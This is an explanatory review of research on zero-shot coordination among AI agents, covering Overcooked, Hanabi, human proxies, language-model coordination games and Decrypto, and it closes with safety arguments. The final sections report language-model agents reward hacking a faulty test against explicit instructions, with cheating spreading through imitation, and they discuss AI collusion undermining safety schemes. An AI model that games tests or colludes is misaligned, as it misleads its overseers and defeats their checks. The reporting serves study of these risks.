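Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same thing happens in Overcooked, one of the most popular tests of coordination. They trained ten agents in the usual way and ten with more varied starting positions. They repeatedly had the second group play with one another, saved every tenth situation, and started later training games from those. Each agent still trained only with itself, so no two agents could develop a shared convention during training.

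| Kitchen | Cross-play, usual training | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap to self-play, usual training | Gap to self-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 257 | 255 | 2 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 276 | 0 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Two kitchens had hardly any gap to begin with. In the other three, the wider range of situations raised cross-play scores considerably, but a substantial gap remained in two of them. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked mostly tests whether an agent can handle unfamiliar situations and is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Their procedure diagnoses the problem but doesn't solve it, since it requires the agents to play together before the test.

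Their replacement, OvercookedV2, makes communication necessary. Agents see only the area around them, starting positions can be random, and there are several recipes. A display shows which recipe to cook, but only agents near it can read it, and delivering the wrong dish can carry a penalty. Three groups of kitchens pose different problems:

- In Grounded Coordination, the agent that sees the recipe can place items on a counter as a signal or pay to press a button that reveals the recipe to its partner. This is Cat and Dog spread over a whole game.
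- In Test-Time Protocol Formation, there is no such button, but both agents learn whether a delivery was correct. They have to use this feedback to work out a code during the game, which a fixed set of signals can't replace.
- In Demo Cook, there is neither a button nor feedback. An agent can show the recipe only by starting to cook it.

Ten agents from each of four training methods played in these kitchens. One method was Fictitious Co-Play, which trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. The scores below are for the simpler kitchen in each group.

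| Kitchen | Self-play agents with themselves | Self-play agents in cross-play | Varied starts in cross-play | Other-play in cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play in cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

The new design works as planned in the first two kitchens, where varied starts no longer solve the problem. In Demo Cook, varied starts more than triple the cross-play score, so unfamiliar situations still account for much of the difficulty there. In recordings of the games, self-play agents put an ingredient on the middle counter as a signal, and their new partners stall or repeatedly deliver the wrong dish.

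Other-play, which permuted the ingredients, led to higher cross-play scores than self-play training in all six kitchens, but these scores remained far below what agents achieved with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues did not include off-belief learning in the comparison. They expect it to do well in Grounded Coordination, where it should learn to use the button, and badly in Test-Time Protocol Formation.

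### Playing with people

Fictitious Co-Play comes from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), in which Strouse, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind trained Overcooked agents to work with people. They trained 32 self-play agents and saved each one at the beginning of training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. They then trained a best response to all 96 partners. Agents trained from different random seeds learn different conventions, and the earlier versions represent less skilled partners.

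In the study, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents in five kitchens. After every second game, they said which of their last two partners they preferred. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries, and people preferred that agent to every alternative. One alternative had trained with a model that imitated human players, but that model learned from half of only 25 recorded games.

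When the earlier versions of the partners were left out, Fictitious Co-Play's average with an imitation of a human player fell from 10.6 deliveries to 4.7. This fits the diagnosis of Gessler and colleagues, because unskilled partners leave a kitchen in many states that skilled ones never would. People may have liked the agent because it kept working in a messy kitchen and moved out of their way, more than because it understood their conventions.

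At about the same time, Rui Zhao and colleagues developed Maximum Entropy Population training, which adds a reward for variety across the population and gives the best response more practice with the partners it does worst with. They tested it in Overcooked with human proxies and real people, and reported that it did better than the baselines, which included TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play.

In Hanabi, good scores did not make people like their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues, most of them at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, had 29 people play three games with an other-play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The players did not know which partner they were playing with, and the order varied.

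The two agents' scores did not differ significantly, but the players clearly preferred SmartBot. They found it more reliable, trusted it more and understood it better. Three people scored 24 in a game with the other-play agent, and all three still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One of them scored a total of 70 points in three games with the other-play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

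Experienced players rated other-play much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. After the other-play agent had ignored several hints, one player complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Siu and colleagues point out that other-play assumes a partner who is also trying to coordinate without prior agreement. Human Hanabi players often agree on conventions before a game and discuss it afterwards. The study shows that a team's score may not reflect how badly one partner thinks the cooperation is going. It had few novices and only one agent of each kind, so it can't show that people prefer rule-based partners in general.

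### A shared test with human proxies

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and a later team can't repeat them with the same partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), by Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, including Lupu, offers a substitute for human partners in Hanabi. The team built four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games, from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live.

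The first step was behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict a person's move from everything that person had seen so far. These clones play well in familiar situations but can't recover from unusual ones. The two-player clones lost all their lives in 11 and 18 per cent of games with copies of themselves, and the three-player clones did so in 76 and 66 per cent.

The second step therefore continued training by self-play, with a penalty for moving away from the clone:

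L = (1 − λ) · L_RL + λ · KL(clone ‖ proxy)

L_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The KL term measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets the weight of this penalty, between 0.1 and 0.3 for the four proxies. After training, the proxies lost all their lives in at most 0.34 per cent of games. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 points when playing with copies of themselves, close to the human average of 23.09. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, about two points below the human average of 22.94.

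Without the penalty, self-play would replace human conventions with new ones. In a separate two-player experiment, an agent trained without it played well with itself but badly with the clone it had started from. The agent predicted 33 per cent of human moves, compared with 67 per cent for the clone.

Entrants receive 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games to train on. Dizdarević and colleagues keep the rest of the data and the proxies themselves private so that nobody can tune an agent to them. Each entrant registers in advance and gets one run of 1,000 games in each setting through an online interface. Entrants can also take on an optional second task, predicting human moves in games they have not seen.

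Dizdarević and colleagues tested several families of methods:

| Method | Human games used | Two players, mean | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, fourth level | None | 21.04 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | Released games | 19.41 | 11.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by penalised self-play | Released games | 12.76 | 14.03 |
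| Self-play (independent PPO) | None | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | None | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1, rules only | None | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | Released games | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| Human proxies with each other | Full data | 22.76 | 20.86 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies without using any human games. In Lucas and Allen's pool, however, it did worse than every other method. Both tests used partners from outside the method, so an agent's result depends on which outside partners it is tested with. One likely reason for the difference is that human players build their conventions on what a hint literally reveals, as off-belief agents do, whereas self-play agents can give a hint any meaning.

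The methods that learn from people seem to be limited mainly by the amount of data. A best response to a clone trained on the full data scored 22.59 with two players and 18.80 with three, while the version limited to the released games scored 19.41 and 11.89. With three players, the clone trained on only the released games was too weak to be of much use as a training partner.

Other-play had a median of 19 in the two-player game but a mean of 13.91, so it often did well but also often lost all its points. The self-play baseline used the low entropy weight that Forkel and colleagues later improved on, so better settings might narrow the gap. However, agents that are compatible with one another don't necessarily suit human conventions.

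DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played Hanabi without any training on the game. In one version, its prompt also explained the basic conventions of the website's players. This nearly doubled its two-player score, but its median was still zero because it lost all its lives in at least half of the games. With three players it had the highest score, though off-belief learning was not entered. It led the improved clone by only 0.59 points, and it played 100 games while the others played 1,000. The printed prompt mistakenly lists three hint tokens and eight lives instead of eight hint tokens and three lives, which may have hurt its play, although later lines imply the right numbers. These scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

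### How far a proxy can stand in for a person

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies play like people. In two-player games, a proxy's most likely move matched the human's 63 per cent of the time, and the human's move was among the proxy's two most likely moves 82 per cent of the time. In three-player games, the most likely move matched only 43 or 44 per cent of the time. The proxies gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played. In one game analysed move by move, a proxy followed the human conventions 88 per cent of the time, and most of its mistakes came from applying the wrong convention.

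All these checks compare the proxies with recorded games between people, or with clones of those people. They don't show how a person would respond to an unfamiliar artificial partner, which the challenge is supposed to measure. A proxy can take into account its partner's earlier moves in a game, but it carries nothing over from one game to the next. The people in the study by Siu and colleagues scored higher in their second set of games than in their first, probably because they were learning. Some also became frustrated and stopped trying to work with the agent, which proxies don't do.

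The players behind the data all use the H-Group conventions, a large written collection of strategies for Hanabi. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the data still contain a variety of styles because players combine these strategies in many ways. But an agent that does well with the proxies has shown that it can work with experienced players from one community, and it might do much worse with a family playing at home.

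The proxies are most useful for comparing agents under the same conditions and for rejecting those that clearly fail. Dizdarević and colleagues regard games between people and the proxies as the ultimate validation, but leave them to future work. They propose comparing the scores and the players' experience in these games with those from games between people.

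## Language-model agents and the case for coordination as safety work

The agents in most of these experiments trained on a game before playing it with strangers. A language model can play from a written description alone, as DeepSeek-R1 did with the human proxies. Developers already combine language-model agents. Hayler and colleagues give the example of the coding tool Cursor, in which agents built on models from different companies write code together. They test whether language-model agents can coordinate the first time they meet, using games small enough to show why the agents fail.

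The study covers two kinds of agent. A text agent receives the rules, its role and everything it has seen so far, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent receives only the rules and writes a program for both roles. The prompts also include an explanation of cross-play and an instruction to get the highest possible score in it.

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast played nine games as text agents, each paired with a copy of itself. Hayler and colleagues set a failure threshold for each game, such as a score of zero or less in Cat and Dog, and expect a robust agent almost never to fall that low. By this standard, both models failed too often in seven of the games, at rates from 4 to 53 per cent. They were reliable only in the other two, which involve passing each other in a narrow tunnel and choosing the same lever over ten rounds.

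### Two "natural" conventions

In Cat and Dog, pairs of different models averaged well below the 5 points that Alice can secure by removing the wall. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it scored well when paired with itself. In a failed game with GPT-5.2, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but then treated "on means cat" as the usual reading. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite reading "the natural convention" and guessed dog.

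Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times. As Alice, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the best strategy and removed the wall. The game's wording also affected the models' choices, although the rewards stayed the same. GPT models removed the wall more often when the light was red or blue instead of on or off, while Qwen3-14B bailed out more often, especially when the rules were in German.

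In another version, the prompt told each model that its partner was a copy of itself. GPT-5.2 then removed the wall in only about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent. Signalling could have made sense, since a copy is the partner most likely to share a convention, but GPT-5.2 turned the light on for both animals, so even a perfect copy could not have used it to tell them apart.

Results for newer models are mixed. The table shows how often three of them removed the wall at different levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model can write before it answers:

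| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

More reasoning helped all three, but GPT-5.6 Sol still chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2. With GPT-5 mini, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.23 to 0.86, because the model more often relied on a shared convention that didn't exist. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in every game it played as Alice, though it played only five games with each partner. General ability therefore poorly predicts how well a model will do in this game.

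Code agents relied even more on arbitrary conventions. Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. In Cat and Dog, these programs averaged 9.75 when one program played both roles, 2.41 with another program by the same model and −0.51 with programs by other models. Many used alphabetical order, in which "cat" comes before "dog" and "off" before "on", but others started from "on". Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, the word for dog (*Hund*) comes before the word for cat (*Katze*).

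Labels can also help. In a small card game with two equally good conventions, code agents from different models averaged 9.53 out of 10 because nearly all of them matched the labels in alphabetical order. An agent that ignored the labels would have to settle for a safe score of 8. Text agents matched human scores in Hint-Guess, where a player shows one of their own cards to identify a card in the partner's hand. But labels can conflict with rewards. When one lever had a slightly higher reward and another had a big red arrow, Gemini 3 Pro chose the lever with the higher reward, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs.

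Hayler and colleagues then tested text agents in a reduced Hanabi with three colours, three ranks, three hints and one life. The models scored well below the 7.7 points out of 9 that independent PPO reaches with a high entropy bonus. Most failures again came from conventions that only one player followed. For example, the player receiving a hint often assumed that every hinted card should be played, although the player giving it had not meant that.

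### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose helping such agents with a coordination-friendly definition, a short text of general principles that independent developers would all give their agents. They compare it to the constitutions that some AI developers write to guide their models' conduct. The definition plays the same role as the shared training method in the original zero-shot protocol. It also comes close to what Treutlein and colleagues' stricter protocol would allow, since it states an idea and contains no code.

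The hand-written version tells an agent to avoid any action that assumes an arbitrary convention. It gives two checks: whether a different, equivalent signalling convention would work as well, and whether two symmetric players could swap the roles the plan gives them. Hayler and colleagues added this text to the prompt. The table shows how often text agents playing with copies of themselves failed without and with the added text.

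| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 8% | 4% | 14% | 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% | 3% | 20% | 13% |
| Brittle Bridge | 14% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
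| Matrix Game | 34% | 3% | 22% | 16% |
| Permuted Levers | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The effect is clearest in Cat and Dog. In a later test, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every pairing when they had the definition. Showing them examples of good coordination in other games was much less reliable.

An agent can fail less often and still score worse. Ad-Hoc Conventions resembles ten rounds of Cat and Dog, so partners can agree on a code during play. Without the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With it, both scored exactly 50, because they gave up points for the safe option in every round. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and expect off-belief learning to have the same weakness. They prefer under-coordination to relying on conventions that may fail badly.

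In Brittle Bridge, two players must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the definition, Grok 4.1 Fast failed more often because each copy waited for the other to go first. But its average score improved from about −150 to −16, since the players no longer risked the 1,000-point penalty for a collapse.

The definition helped code agents much less. It raised their average score with programs written by other models in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46 and helped in the game with the red arrow, but did not narrow the gap between self-play and cross-play elsewhere. It also did not improve text agents' scores in the reduced Hanabi.

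Hayler and colleagues therefore searched automatically for a better definition. One language model proposed changes to the text, and a critic revised code agents' programs to comply with each version. The search kept versions that improved cross-play in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. Under the resulting definition, an agent should prefer actions that still make sense if the partner interprets the situation differently. This definition is about a third as long as the hand-written one and worked better for Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent. It also modestly improved results when code agents from different models played together, but it did not help in Hanabi either.

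### What Decrypto tests

Hayler and colleagues attribute the failures partly to weak theory of mind, but their games cannot distinguish this from a failure to notice that no convention exists. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) tests theory of mind more directly, using a board game in which Alice and Bob share four secret keywords. Each turn, Alice receives a three-digit code, with each digit standing for a keyword, and gives one public hint per digit. Bob and an opponent, Eve, then guess the code. Eve doesn't know the keywords, but she can learn from earlier hints because the players reveal the code after each turn. Alice and Bob lose after two wrong guesses by Bob or two correct ones by Eve, and win if they last eight turns.

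Alice needs hints that are clear to Bob but obscure to Eve. Bob therefore has to consider what Alice expects Eve to understand. Lupu and colleagues express this as

P_Bob(m | u) ∝ P_Lit(m | u)^(λβ) × (1 − P_Eve(m | u))^(λε)

Here m is a possible code and u is the set of hints. P_Lit is the probability of the code if Bob takes the hints literally, and P_Eve is the probability that Eve would guess it. λ measures how consistently Alice chooses good hints, β measures how much a misunderstanding would matter, and ε measures how much an interception would matter. Whenever an interception matters, Bob should give less weight to codes that Eve would easily guess from the hints, because Alice would have avoided hints that made her code so easy to guess.

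In one test, a model playing Alice chose its hints and then had to predict Eve's guess. Eve intercepted about 52 per cent of codes, but every model except Llama 3.1-70B predicted an interception on nearly every turn, even the first, when Eve can only guess at random. The models were using keywords that Eve did not have, and reminding them of this in the prompt did not help. They also did not use their predictions to choose different hints, as an Alice who expects an interception should.

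Another test adapts an experiment with children. A model playing Eve guesses the keywords, learns the true ones, and then must say what it had thought or what another interceptor would think. Most models avoided naming the true keywords, but none reproduced its original guess more than 10 per cent of the time. Llama 3.1-70B again did slightly better than newer reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

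Models also had trouble interpreting people's hints. In ten games between human partners, Bob guessed wrongly 11 times. When models took Bob's place and received the same hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 13 wrong guesses, and the others averaged between 17 and 20. These models are now old and the human sample is small. Lupu and colleagues warn that a good score would not show theory of mind in general, since the benchmark doesn't test whether a model understands intentions or emotions.

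### From compatible agents to safety

Hayler and colleagues call their definitions an "alignment-oriented mechanism" for safer and more transparent coordination, but they consider success in their games necessary, not sufficient, for coordination in the real world. Lupu and colleagues hope that Decrypto will lead to models with "a strong social and human-centric behaviour". Lupu has also co-written two papers on the safety of individual language models: *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), on generating varied adversarial prompts, and *CURATe* (2024), which introduces a benchmark for personalised alignment in AI assistants.

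The cooperative AI topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, presents the field as part of AI safety because cooperation failures could create existential risks. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines the field more broadly, as research that helps people and machines improve their joint welfare. The paper distinguishes it from alignment, which it describes as a "vertical" problem of making an agent do what its user wants. Cooperative AI mainly concerns "horizontal" problems between parties whose interests all count.

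The safety argument starts from the expectation that agents from many developers will interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can copy an agent cheaply, and that competition favours agents that act and adapt without human involvement. Its co-authors include Foerster but not Lupu.

These agents may each serve their users well but together cause harm. Hammond and colleagues demonstrate this with two versions of GPT-3.5, one trained to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it. The experiment shows how harmful a clash can be, but because the researchers trained the models on conflicting rules,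 it doesn't show how common clashes are.

Tests of one agent at a time would miss this failure, so the argument concludes that developers must train and test agents for compatibility. Cross-play is such a test, but it covers only part of the problem. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together.
- Conflict: agents with different goals reach a result that is worse than another they could have reached, as when they exhaust a shared resource.
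- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by keeping prices high in a market.

Research on zero-shot coordination addresses miscoordination, which Hammond and colleagues expect to become less of a problem as AI improves. If agents share a goal and can communicate, one can announce a plan and the others can follow it. Miscoordination would then remain a danger mainly when agents must decide in a split second, or when communicating would take a lot of resources or reveal private information.

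The results for language models only partly contradict this forecast. Stronger models did not reliably do better in Cat and Dog, but its rules prevent the players from talking. Hayler and colleagues cite work by Ramesh and colleagues on the full game of Hanabi, in which teams of different language models scored higher when the models were stronger. The best averaged around 15 points, but a program drew logical inferences for them, and losing every life did not reduce their score to zero as it usually does.

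### Shared goals, commercial incentives and collusion

Zero-shot coordination assumes that all players receive the same reward, which isn't true of assistants that negotiate for different people. An agent trained only in team games never has to deal with a partner that might gain by lying or breaking a promise. Dafoe and colleagues themselves treat pure common interest as an edge case and call for more research on mixed motives. Still, some important situations come close to a shared reward. For two cars on the same road, avoiding a crash matters far more than getting ahead, and a company may give several of its own agents a single task. These examples support the research where interests nearly coincide, but they don't show that its results apply to bargaining or conflict.

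Another objection is that firms would develop coordination without help from safety researchers because it is commercially useful; a car that can't share the road, for example, won't sell. But a firm's strongest incentive is to make its own agents work together, and the Hanabi experiments showed that agents can coordinate almost perfectly with the partners they trained with and still fail with unfamiliar ones. Compatibility with a competitor's agents requires common tests or principles, which no single firm can establish. Dafoe and colleagues add that early conventions tend to last, so researchers should work on them before a bad one becomes standard. These are good reasons for public research on compatibility, but they don't show that it reduces risk more than other safety work would.

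The most serious objection is that better coordination could help AI systems act together against people's interests. Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperative skills can help a group exclude or coerce others. Hammond and colleagues list collusion as a threat to safety schemes that set AI systems against one another. An agent that predicts its partner well can use that ability for good or bad ends, and a cross-play score doesn't distinguish between the two.

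Some of the methods may make harmful coordination harder. Off-belief learning and coordination-friendly definitions discourage private codes, so an agent's actions should be easier for outsiders to interpret. However, none of these studies tested whether agents trained this way would refuse to join a harmful plan.

Vaid (2026) provides evidence in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* that bad behaviour can spread between agents. Vaid gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and forbade them to write code aimed at the test. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. When this record showed a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent when it showed only honest work. Rejecting the cheats did not stop them from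 spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated.

Vaid's setting differs from zero-shot coordination in several ways. His agents could copy one another's work, and most were instances of a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. He planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents also didn't need to coordinate, since each could cheat successfully whatever the others did. The study therefore shows imitation rather than a joint plan, and provides little evidence about whether better coordination would lead to collusion. It does support testing agents in groups, because most of these agents behaved well alone.

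Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents reduced the share of agents cheating after three rounds from 30 to 12 per cent. But in smaller teams where the record already showed an accepted cheat, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.
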